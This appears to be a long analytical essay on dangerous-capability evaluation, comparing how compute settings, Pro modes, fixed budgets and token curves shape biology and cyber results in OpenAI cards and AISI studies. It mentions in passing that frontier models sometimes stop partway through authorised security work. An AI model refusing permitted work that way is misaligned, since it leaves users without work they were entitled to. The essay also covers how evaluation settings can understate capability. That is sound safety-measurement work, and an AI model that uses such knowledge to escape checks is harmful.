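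Shortly after the GPT-5.4 release, the two researchers who had run the wrong model published a criticism of OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.4 Pro with no public safety evaluation. They argued that it was probably the best model in the world at several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. In their accidental run, GPT-5.2 Pro had done substantially better in biology than the Thinking version. They estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best model at such tasks for about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI hosts the model and screens requests about weapons. But they worried about the precedent, and that outsiders would underestimate what the best available models could do.

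Readers then pointed the researchers to OpenAI's earlier statements about o3-pro and GPT-5. The researchers corrected the post, withdrawing the claim that nobody had noticed the problem and accepting that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software around it. They still recommended that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation test such models quickly after release. They thought OpenAI's exception for GPT-5 supported this. OpenAI had run separate biology tests on GPT-5 Pro because the model was close to a threshold, and outsiders couldn't check whether the same reasoning applied to GPT-5.4 or whether OpenAI had tested its Pro version privately.

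The correction weakens the claim that OpenAI had released an untested model, since OpenAI had tested the weights, but it doesn't weaken the complaint about information. The standard results may be enough for OpenAI to choose safeguards and still leave governments and researchers with an outdated picture of what customers can buy.

Seven weeks after GPT-5.4, OpenAI again stated its policy explicitly, with qualifications. It now "generally" treats GPT-5.5's results as proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, and tests Pro separately "in certain cases" where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. The policy appears in the introduction to the GPT-5.5 card, so it covers all safety results, including those on dangerous capabilities.

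The introduction to the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 has no similar sentence about Pro. OpenAI explains there that it reports results as curves across levels of reasoning effort. In September, it offered GPT-6 Astra Pro to customers on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's launch post have a single column for Astra, with a note that each score is the maximum at any effort. That maximum doesn't cover parallel compute, so a Pro customer might be able to get a better score. Google and xAI face the same choice when they test Deep Think modes and multi-agent versions.

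### What OpenAI tested separately on GPT-5.5 Pro

The GPT-5.5 card shows what "certain cases" meant in practice. OpenAI discusses Pro by name in connection with four capability tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, refusals excluded | below 80% | 81.67% | 80%, the expert consensus |
| Biochemistry knowledge | 32.32% | 39.26% | 30.97%, GPT-5.4 Thinking |
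| CVE-Bench | slightly higher than earlier models | slightly higher than earlier models | earlier models |
| Professional CTFs | at the ceiling | not run | no room for improvement |

The tacit knowledge test asks about things that people usually learn only by working in a lab. Pro scored above the expert baseline and the standard model scored below it, but the test has only 60 questions, so this doesn't clearly show that the proxy failed. Pro answered 49 questions correctly (81.67%), one more than the 48 needed to match the 80% baseline. On a test this small, chance alone typically moves a score near 80% by about five points.

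How refusals are scored matters more here than the use of Pro. Models decline some of these questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking got 65% before this adjustment and 83.8% after. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 scored higher than Terra, which got 84.1% with refusals counted as correct. So the standard GPT-5.5 was already above the baseline on the more cautious measure, and Pro's result gave OpenAI no new reason for concern.

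The biochemistry result is more informative. Pro scored 6.94 points above the standard GPT-5.5, about five times the 1.35-point gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to the standard GPT-5.5. A reader who saw only the standard scores would have concluded that little had changed.

OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if the score rose by 30% from one model to the next. It apparently meant percentage points, because it compared GPT-5.5's increase of 1.35 points directly with this figure. Pro's increase of 8.29 points is also far below 30. If the threshold were relative, however, the choice of setting would determine whether the result came close to it, because Pro's score is about 27% higher than GPT-5.4's, while the standard model's is about 4% higher.

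CVE-Bench requires a model to find and exploit real weaknesses in web applications without a description of the weakness or access to the source code. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges and scored them by pass@1 over three attempts, because it wanted to measure consistency. A consistent attacker needs fewer tries and is harder to detect. Pro is worth testing here because its parallel compute might turn an occasional success into a reliable one. OpenAI reported only that both versions did slightly better than previous models, so Pro's extra computation apparently made little difference.

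OpenAI left Pro out of the CTF tests because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. This is reasonable, since a model with nearly full marks has little room to improve, but measuring how much stronger Pro is would take harder tasks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI switched to 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with high compute. Sol scored 96.7% on them, so the new set was nearly saturated at its first use. On the cyber range, where one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass, standard GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, so Pro could have added at most one.

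### When the proxy holds and when it fails

Let s be the standard model's score, g the gain from the stronger setting, and T the capability threshold. The stronger setting can't change the decision if s is already at or above T, because the safeguards apply anyway, or if s + g is still below T. Relying on the standard score therefore gives the wrong answer only when s is below T and s + g reaches it. OpenAI's two reasons for testing GPT-5 Pro in biology correspond to these terms: parallel compute could add something (g), and the model was near the threshold (s close to T).

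In this form the rule needs an estimate of g, which the developer can't get from the standard model alone. In the GPT-5.5 results, g varied a great deal: it was small on CVE-Bench but about seven points in biochemistry. A developer who wants to rely on the proxy therefore has to run at least a few tests on Pro, preferably ones where the standard model scores neither near zero nor near full marks. The developer should repeat this for each new model, because a better combining method could raise g while the weights stay the same.

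OpenAI's models have mostly satisfied the rule since GPT-5, because OpenAI already treated them as High, and by GPT-5.4 it did so in both domains. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cyber because the model met all the warning levels OpenAI had set in advance, though OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be certain the model had the relevant abilities. Better scores for GPT-5.4 Pro would have confirmed the rating without changing it, so the proxy was adequate for deciding whether the High safeguards applied to Pro.

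The next level, Critical, is where a stronger setting could still change the rating. In biology, it covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against three indicative thresholds for this level, and Sol was below all of them. One test asks the model to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will package their genetic material. Sol's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.529 with the laboratory results, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, and OpenAI set the threshold at 0.600. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528. Parallel compute might close a gap of about 0.07, so a Pro result would be particularly useful here.

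The margin can also change because the threshold moves, even if the model stays the same. One of the other tests asks the model to pick out the one protein in five that binds to its target. OpenAI set the threshold for concern at 50% correct in April 2026, then lowered it to 30% in July after surveying 20 independent experts. A standard score that was safely below the old threshold, even allowing for Pro's gain, may not be safely below the new one. On the DNA design test, the threshold rose from an 80% win rate over existing software to 90%.

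To test for the Critical level in cyber, OpenAI went beyond the standard setting. It gave GPT-5.5, and later GPT-5.6 Sol, high test-time compute and software that could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days, and ran them against widely used, well-defended programs. Automated checks verified whether the weaknesses they reported could be exploited. Neither model produced a complete working attack. A single Pro request probably uses less parallel compute than this, so the result is better evidence about Pro than an ordinary test of the standard model would be.

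OpenAI then applied Sol's result to Terra and Luna without repeating the exercise, because those models are smaller and did worse on tests such as the internal CTFs. If the strongest model fails with the most computation, the weaker ones will very probably fail too. This inference from stronger to weaker is safer than the one from standard to Pro, but it depends on ranking the models' abilities correctly, and the ranking can vary by subject. Terra beat Sol on the tacit knowledge questions, perhaps only by chance, while Sol was clearly ahead on the CTFs.

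OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra itself met the Critical threshold in cyber. OpenAI's framework has no higher level for Astra Pro to reach, so the standard result settles the classification. OpenAI still has to decide how strong the safeguards need to be. The success rate and cost of an attack matter for that decision, and parallel compute can change both.

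## The case for a fixed budget, and the case for a curve

People also use dangerous capability tests to compare models. A government may want to know how fast cyber ability is rising from one release to the next, and Meta justified releasing CWM by comparing it with open models that people could already download. A fair comparison gives every model the same chance to perform well. Results from each model's strongest configuration may not be comparable because some developers search harder for it than others, and results from standard settings may not be comparable because defaults differ. Some evaluators therefore give every model the same small budget, while others test each model over a wide range of budgets and publish the whole curve.

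### One disclosed budget for every model

In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues for the fixed budget. He works at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security firm, and the paper introduces a small language model for security work. He compared it with other models on Cybench, a public set of CTFs, using a mode that splits 40 challenges into 171 smaller questions. Each model got one attempt per question and at most five calls, with up to 200,000 input tokens and 32,000 output tokens. Extended thinking was off, and every model ran in the same scaffold. After each question the software revealed the right answer, so one failure didn't block the rest of the challenge.

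His reason is that success rises with the number of attempts, turns and reasoning tokens, so a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". He points out that OpenAI scores CTFs by pass@12 over 16 attempts and that Anthropic reports Cybench with extended thinking on. He objects that their cards omit details an outsider would need to repeat the test. He concludes that a best-of-k score with extended thinking "cannot share an axis" with a pass@1 score under a fixed budget.

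A chart that mixed pass@1 and pass@12 scores could rank a weaker model above a much better one. A model that solves each challenge 10% of the time scores 10% under pass@1 and about 72% under pass@12, if its attempts are independent. A model that solves each challenge half the time scores only 50% under pass@1.

A small budget can also distinguish between models that score too similarly under a generous one. Alias Robotics used to score whole Cybench challenges by pass@3, with hundreds of interactions per attempt, until the strongest models solved more than 80% of them. It then set tighter limits, and the best score was 56.1%.

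Mayoral-Vilches calls his scores a floor that other people can reproduce, and he doesn't claim that they show how dangerous a model is. He accepts best-of-k scores as upper bounds for managing risk. His objection to the model cards is therefore mainly about comparison, and someone could accept his rule for ranking models and still want large budgets for safety decisions.

### What a small budget rewards

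His results show how much a tight limit can affect a ranking:

| Model | Parameters | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| alias3-max | 800 billion | 56.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 54.4% |
| alias3-mini | 30 billion | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | undisclosed | 29.2% |
| alias3-micro | 4 billion | 21.1% |
| Kolibri-1 | 78 billion | 5.3% |

Alias Robotics makes the three alias models, including the one in first place. Mayoral-Vilches fixed the protocol before running the tests and says outsiders have confirmed the result for alias3-micro, the model the paper introduces. Still, it is surprising that Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's newest models, came behind a specialist with 30 billion parameters. Specialised training may explain part of the gap. Opus also ran in only 38 of the 40 challenge environments, but its score is still out of 171. Refusals may also have made it miss some questions,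 since Mayoral-Vilches complains that frontier models sometimes stop partway through authorised security work. Five calls may also suit it badly.

Kolibri-1 is the clearest case of a model that the limits suited badly. Mayoral-Vilches read its transcripts and found that 117 of the 171 questions ended after five steps without an answer. Of its 50 wrong answers, 41 were recorded because the model wrote "answer:" while only narrating, which ended the question. Kolibri-1 got 4 questions right under Cybench's original rule for recognising answers and 9 under a modified rule. Every model faced the same rule, but Kolibri-1 was unusually prone to triggering it by accident.

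With a budget this small, a high score mostly shows that a model finds the answer quickly. That speed may matter to a security professional who runs a model on one workstation, but it may not matter to an attacker who can leave an agent running overnight.

The limit matters even more when the models come from different generations. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. A low cap therefore hides part of the newer model's lead and can make progress look slower than it is. AISI's estimate of the recent trend in cyber is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. Tasks that take a person longer also tend to need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first, and these are often the ones that matter most in a cyberattack.

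Fixed budgets also make two results comparable only if both testers chose the same budget. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, have typically allowed from about 473,000 to 16 million tokens per attempt. Testers also state their limits in different units, such as turns, hours or output tokens. A shared budget would solve this, but the field would have to agree on one and keep it as models changed.

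### Plotting the score against tokens

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, propose a curve instead of a fixed budget in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran models with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test, and recorded when each attempt succeeded.

The curve has a simple definition. For attempt i, let sᵢ be its final score, which on a pass-or-fail task is 1 if any answer it submitted was right and 0 otherwise. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first reached that score, counting input, output and reasoning. The attempt then contributes

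Sᵢ(t) = 0 if t < κᵢ, and Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if t ≥ κᵢ

at a budget of t tokens. The capability curve is the average over all N attempts:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

Suppose two models each make four attempts at one task, with a cap of 10 million tokens per attempt. Model A succeeds after 0.5 million, 2 million and 8 million tokens and fails the fourth time. Model B succeeds after 0.2 million and 0.6 million tokens and fails twice.

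| Tokens allowed per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 million | 25% | 50% |
| 2 million | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 75% | 50% |

A tester who stops at 1 million tokens will report that B is twice as good as A, while one who stops at 10 million will report that A is ahead by 25 points. Both measurements are correct, because a fixed-budget score is one point on the curve. Publishing the curve gives Mayoral-Vilches the matched comparison he wants at every budget in the range, provided the other settings match too.

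McFadyen and colleagues note that the high end of the curve indicates what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the low end how accessible an ability is to everyone else. If a Model C also reached 75%, but within 1 million tokens, it would score the same as A in a single test at 10 million, although misusing it would take far fewer tokens. AISI adds that the price of tokens keeps falling, so a budget that is too expensive for most attackers today may become affordable while the model is still in use.

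Under this definition, the curve can never go down, because a success stays counted at every larger budget. A curve across effort levels can go down, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on Terminal-Bench between high and xhigh. On a test with partial credit, the definition also counts an attempt as zero until it reaches its best score. An attempt that earned 0.6 early and 0.7 much later would count as zero until it reached 0.7, so the left side of the curve may be too low.

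The third feature keeps the cost down because one long run gives the score at every smaller budget. The tester only has to look up when each attempt succeeded. This assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller cap, which is probably false if the agent sees a countdown.

### What the institute asks evaluators to report

McFadyen and colleagues make three recommendations:

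- Report capability as a function of the computation the model could use, rather than as one score at a fixed budget.
- Treat the choices in the test protocol as part of the evaluation's design, and state them.
- When comparing generations of models, use the same protocol and matched budgets over a wide range, especially where the result informs safety or policy.

The second recommendation matters because a curve depends on many choices besides the budget. In the main experiment, the team ran OpenAI's models at high effort and Anthropic's at xhigh, with at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. The scaffold compacted the history once it passed 130,000 tokens. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, though a separate model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

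They also varied the feedback. In one condition the agent learned whether each answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first success. In the other it learned only that the software had saved its answer. The first condition is realistic for a CTF, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but it may not be for a biology question. Someone who asks a model why a virus culture failed can need weeks in a laboratory to find out that its explanation was wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, feedback would let any model reach the right answer by elimination within four tries, so the curve would climb to 100% without showing any knowledge. The team avoided this problem in Humanity's Last Exam, their general-knowledge test, by leaving out the multiple-choice questions, but several of the standard biology tests are multiple-choice.

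Crediting any correct submission has a similar effect. When the team counted only the first or the last answer in the condition without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. A person who can't judge the answers has to pick one, so for biology the stricter count is probably closer to what a novice would get.

The third recommendation, to compare models at matched budgets over a wide range, addresses the problem with older models. Such a comparison shows whether a newer model is ahead at every budget or only when both have many tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest of six models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A comparison at one small budget would have missed much of that difference.

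### OpenAI's effort curves

In the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, OpenAI replaced single scores with "a curve across different levels of effort", which it said gives a fuller picture of what the model can do and how much effort that takes. OpenAI had already said so in a preview edition of the card, before the models were generally available. It was an unusual step for a developer, but the curves don't cover every test:

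| Tests in the July card | Threshold they inform | How OpenAI presents the results |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests of laboratory knowledge | High | Charts |
| CTFs and CVE-Bench | High | Charts |
| Three tests of protein and DNA design | Critical | One number per model |
| VulnLMP, a search for new weaknesses in real software | Critical | A written account |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on exploiting known weaknesses | None | Charts |

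The three design tests bear on Critical, the only level at which the biology rating could still have changed. Readers get just one score per model on these tests, so they can't tell whether scores were still rising with effort, which anyone worried about the next threshold would most want to know.

OpenAI measures the resources needed for a result in output tokens, latency and API cost. It estimated latency and cost with simulations based on how its models behave for customers. The latency estimates assume fast API speeds but the cost estimates assume regular prices, so a customer may not get that speed at that price. For ExploitGym, OpenAI plots the share of successful exploits against output tokens, once with a two-hour limit and once with a six-hour limit.

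These axes differ from AISI's, which counts all tokens, including the history that the model processes again on every call. An attempt of 50 calls could therefore sit 25 or more times further to the right on AISI's chart, so the two charts aren't directly comparable. Output tokens better reflect how much the model thought and did, while a budget cap usually limits total tokens.

A developer can plot a token curve from one set of long attempts, but an effort curve needs a separate set at every effort level. The effort curve also shows little about what an agent could do with a larger total budget, which is set separately.

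OpenAI changed its approach a month later. It evaluated dangerous capabilities at maximum effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to Sol and Luna. The promise of curves is gone from the introduction. For tests of how the models behave, such as whether they produce disallowed content, OpenAI used the lowest available reasoning settings, because these cover the vast majority of use. Choosing a different setting for each question is sensible, and advocates of the strongest configuration have asked for it.

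"Upper bound" is too strong, though. In the same card, OpenAI repeats its usual caveat that its evaluations are a lower bound. At best, maximum effort gives an upper bound over the effort settings, and even that isn't reliable, because the highest level doesn't always score highest. Readers could see from the July charts which level did best on a test, but with the August results they have to trust that it was the highest one.

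In September, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra again reported only the model's best score at any effort level. AISI writes that leading providers now support better evaluation and reporting practices for agents, but OpenAI's record since July is mixed.

### What a curve costs and where it ends

Measuring a curve costs much more than testing at a small fixed budget. AISI's CTF suite has 71 tasks, with five attempts at each and a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, so one model could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. Mayoral-Vilches's limits allow at most about 40 million tokens for his whole test, roughly 450 times fewer. At GPT-6 Astra's input price of $10 per million tokens, the AISI maximum would cost almost $180,000, though the actual cost would be lower, partly because attempts stop when they succeed. A large developer can afford this, but many academic groups can't. A small shared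 budget lets them check results and test models that the large institutes ignore. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget scores from cheaper runs, and is also working on "minimum informative budgets", the point at which a model stops reaching new tasks as its budget grows.

Even an expensive curve stops somewhere. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the curve gives only a lower bound, just as a single score does. To judge whether it is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues take the gain over the last doubling of the budget and convert it into points per tenfold increase:

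g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30, so a gain of 1.5 points over the last doubling means g is about 5. They describe growth as weak when g is below 1.

On a test of ordinary size, a single extra success can move a model across this cut-off. With 71 tasks and five attempts each, one success in the 355 attempts is worth 0.28 points. If one attempt succeeds between 25 million and 50 million tokens, g is about 0.94 and growth counts as weak, but if two succeed, g is about 1.9 and it doesn't. The team call the cut-off a descriptive convention, and a safety decision shouldn't rest on which side of it a model falls.

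A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons, and its flatness alone doesn't show which one applies. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both stopped improving with extra tokens. The team think Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

### From a curve to a yes or no

A developer still has to decide whether the model crosses a capability threshold. Let T be the threshold score and t* the smallest budget at which the curve reaches it. The developer then has to judge whether the attackers it worries about could afford t*. Suppose T is 60% in the example above. Model A reaches it at 8 million tokens, which would cost about $80 per attempt at Astra's input price, so almost any attacker could pay. Model B doesn't reach it within 10 million tokens, which shows only that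 its t* is higher than that. The developer would have to test Model B at larger budgets or argue that attackers couldn't afford them.

In the July card OpenAI used the curves more simply, and only their highest points affected the rating. For each biology test at the High level, it compared the best score among its new models with a threshold, usually based on human experts' scores. On the virology test the threshold was 31%, and Sol's best score was well above it. The best scores were above the thresholds on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated the models as High as a precaution.

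OpenAI applied a majority rule to three tests for the Critical level in biology. In August, it didn't run the third, the virus-packaging test, because the other two results were below their thresholds and the third couldn't change the outcome. Skipping the test saved money, and the reasoning is correct under the rule, but it left the updated model with no result on the test where the July version had come closest to the Critical threshold.

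The rest of the curve could still help developers choose safeguards. If a model crosses the High threshold only at maximum effort, a developer could concentrate its strictest monitoring on the few accounts that use that setting. If the model crosses it at low effort, anyone with a cheap subscription can access the capability, and restricting the top setting would achieve little.

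## Does more computation keep raising cyber results?

In AISI's tests, models usually solved more cyber tasks with a larger total token budget, and most were still improving at the largest budget AISI allowed. Developers and institutes have published much less about how reasoning effort affects cyber results, and extra computation has added little in some related kinds of work.

### Fifty million tokens or a thousand turns

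Until about November 2025, testers had some reason to keep budgets small. According to AISI's March 2026 post *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many earlier models' results levelled off quickly as budgets grew. These models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long attempts, so larger budgets mostly increased spending without improving results.

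AISI and Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-5.4 for OpenAI, checked whether this still held. Each ran frontier models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private collection of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, twenty times as many as Pattern Labs gave GPT-5 in 2025. AISI used compaction, and Irregular took a similar approach.

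Larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but newer ones gained more. AISI concluded that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget that cyber tests typically allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities. That is around six tasks if the set was about as large as the 71 challenges in AISI's later data.

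Success also rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that every doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

S(t) ≈ S(t₀) + b × log₂(t / t₀)

Here S(t) is the success rate at a budget of t tokens, t₀ is a starting budget and b is the gain per doubling. AISI illustrates the stakes with a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. There are about 4.6 doublings between those budgets, so b is about 5.4 points, and the formula fills in the rest:

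| Tokens per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 4 million | 10% |
| 8 million | 16% |
| 16 million | 21% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 2.4 billion | 60% |

The last row extends the line far beyond anything AISI tested, and the trend can't continue forever because a success rate stops at 100%. But it does show how results can still be improving without that meaning much to an attacker, because each doubling adds as many tokens as the attempt had already used, for the same five points.

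AISI had enough attempts to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate the true success rates closely, and it warned that the curves and plateaus could shift with more data. It also couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. Models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget, so at least part of the difference seems to come from the models.

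### Ten models on 71 challenges

The study by McFadyen and colleagues has cyber data on more models over a longer period. Its ten models range from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model attempted each of 71 CTFs five times, with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. The software reported whether the agent had solved the challenge but gave no feedback on partial progress.

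All ten models were still improving at the cap. But under the team's cut-off for weak growth, a model counts as improving with as few as two late successes in 355 attempts, so the finding guarantees a gain of only about 0.6 percentage points between 25 million and 50 million tokens. Some models probably gained much more. It is still informative that no model had stopped improving, including o3, which was a year old by then.

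The researchers counted a challenge as within a model's reach if at least two of its five attempts succeeded, so a single lucky run did not count. Newer models had more challenges within reach, and the additional ones tended to be hard. Newer models also solved the challenges within their reach more consistently and with fewer output tokens. A newer model can therefore use fewer tokens on easier challenges and still benefit more from a large budget, because the extra tokens let it continue on challenges that an older model would fail at any budget tested.

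Progress was less regular on individual tasks. In its later analysis of several test suites, AISI noted that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A curve averaged over 71 challenges does not show these declines.

### Long attacks on simulated networks

Cyber ranges require much longer sequences of actions than CTFs. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on two ranges built for AISI's work. One is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

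Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the team saw no plateau. They point out that the person running the agent needs no technical sophistication to get this gain. Anyone who can pay for the tokens can raise the limit, whereas building a better scaffold takes skill.

The model mattered more than the budget, however. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps of the corporate range on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The newer model completed almost six times as many steps, while using ten times the tokens increased the number of steps by at most 59%. Even with the full 59% gain, Opus 4.6 would have averaged about 15.6 steps, just under half the range.

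The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which the team estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32 (43%). These estimates are rough, and AISI has since put the expert's time at about 20 hours. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of seven steps.

McFadyen and colleagues later examined five models on The Last Ones. The curves for the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had flattened, but the three models released between them were still improving at 100 million tokens. This is compatible with the earlier finding of no plateau, because Folkerts and colleagues described the overall trend across their models, while McFadyen and colleagues checked each model's last doubling separately. Mythos Preview also came out after the earlier study's newest model.

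Budget can decide whether a model completes the attack at all. AISI reports that no model finished The Last Ones until it had at least 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the range was beyond every model, including Mythos Preview. AISI has since published the following completion counts:

| Range | Model | Attempts that completed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
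| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 in May 2026, 2 of 10 in the GPT-5.6 card |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |

The Mythos results come from AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and are for a newer version of the model than the one AISI first tested. This version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which the best models had barely begun to solve three months earlier.

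Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. Sol's seven completions are consistent with a true success rate between about 40% and 89%. If Sol and GPT-5.5 were equally able, a gap as large as 7 against 2 would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and one as large as 7 against 3 about 18% of the time. OpenAI's card also reports AISI's results on Doing Life, a range of similar difficulty with more security controls. Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts but never finished, and GPT-5.5 reached that step in one.

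### How the cap changes the trend

AISI also expresses cyber ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

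In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of every 8 months. Leaving out any single model kept the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above the trend.

AISI deliberately kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens, although it acknowledged that this understates what the models can do. A constant cap lets AISI compare models from different years. It also keeps the horizon measurable, because without the cap the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate one. Only six tasks in the suite took experts eight hours or more. Under the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

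Mythos Preview's results on those six tasks also complicate the idea that large budgets are for longer tasks. Its curve on the 71 CTFs was still rising at 50 million tokens. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the late successes must have come from tasks that take people less than eight hours but were difficult for the model.

In July, AISI recalculated the horizons at several budgets. It reused the long attempts, counting a success only if the agent reached it within the smaller budget. It then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to task length, with a statistical penalty. Such penalties are a standard way to get a finite estimate when a model succeeds on nearly everything, which is probably why AISI could now give horizons for budgets where the earlier method had failed.

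Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, and that of another recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The sevenfold increase at the frontier is about 2.8 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, this one test setting can shift the estimate by about 13 months of progress.

The cap affects the trend's slope as well as its level because newer models gain more from additional tokens. Suppose a larger budget raises an older model's horizon from 10 to 20 minutes and the newest model's from 2 hours to 14. The newest model's horizon is 12 times the older one's at the small budget, or 3.6 doublings, and 42 times at the large budget, or 5.4 doublings. The calendar period is the same, so the trend is 50% steeper at the large budget. The older model is invented, but AISI estimates that the trend is about 60%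 steeper for models released in the past year. If the doubling time were four months at 2.5 million tokens, a trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling every two and a half months.

The 14-hour figure is the least reliable of these. In May, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted. The few tasks of eight hours or more strongly affect both this estimate and the steepness of the trend at 50 million tokens.

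To explain why caps matter so much, AISI compared the length of a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. It used 78 of its own CTFs and 211 software tasks from METR. Across both, the tokens needed grow with expert time h according to a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × hᵏ, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person 60 times as long therefore needs between 18 and 60 times as many tokens. AISI adds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. Those amounts grow considerably faster than the fitted law predicts, so they can only be rough orders of magnitude.

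The law also suggests that tokens weren't the only limit. If they had been, twenty times the budget should have let models complete tasks at least twenty times as long, but the measured horizons grew only six or seven times. One possible reason is that the law describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens, which may be a poor guide to how many a model needs to succeed four times out of five. Another is that the models lacked some necessary skills, which more tokens would not supply.

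### Does more effort have the same effect?

None of these results show what happens when a tester raises reasoning effort. McFadyen and colleagues fixed effort and the thinking budget per call in their main experiment, but that experiment covered mathematics, medicine, software and general knowledge. They took the cyber data from earlier AISI tests, for which they report the token caps, number of attempts, feedback and use of compaction, but not the effort level. AISI's March and May posts don't give the effort level either.

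Effort still can't explain why a curve rises from left to right, because AISI reads every point on a curve from the same attempts. An agent run at high effort used that setting at both 1 million and 50 million tokens. The missing effort setting matters more when comparing two models, since one may have run at a level that suited it better. It also matters to anyone repeating the test.

*Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 study of what security agents achieve for their cost, reports running GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable at high effort. Their success on attacking tasks climbed steadily with spending. This agrees with AISI's finding that the total budget affects results even when effort stays the same.

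The most direct evidence on effort comes from the GPT-5.6 card, in which OpenAI charted cyber results across effort levels. The written commentary is short, and it compares the models with one another instead of comparing effort levels:

| Test | Design | OpenAI's commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Internal CTFs | 63 challenges | Sol solves 96.7%; Terra is above GPT-5.5; Luna is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 |
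| CVE-Bench | 34 web applications, three attempts each, scored by pass@1 | Slightly better than earlier models |
| ExploitBench | 41 known weaknesses in a browser component, with credit for partial progress | None on the scores |
| ExploitGym | 869 known weaknesses, with credit only for a working exploit | Sol leads at a given number of output tokens |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 weaknesses to discover in two browser components, scored by pass@1 | None on the scores |

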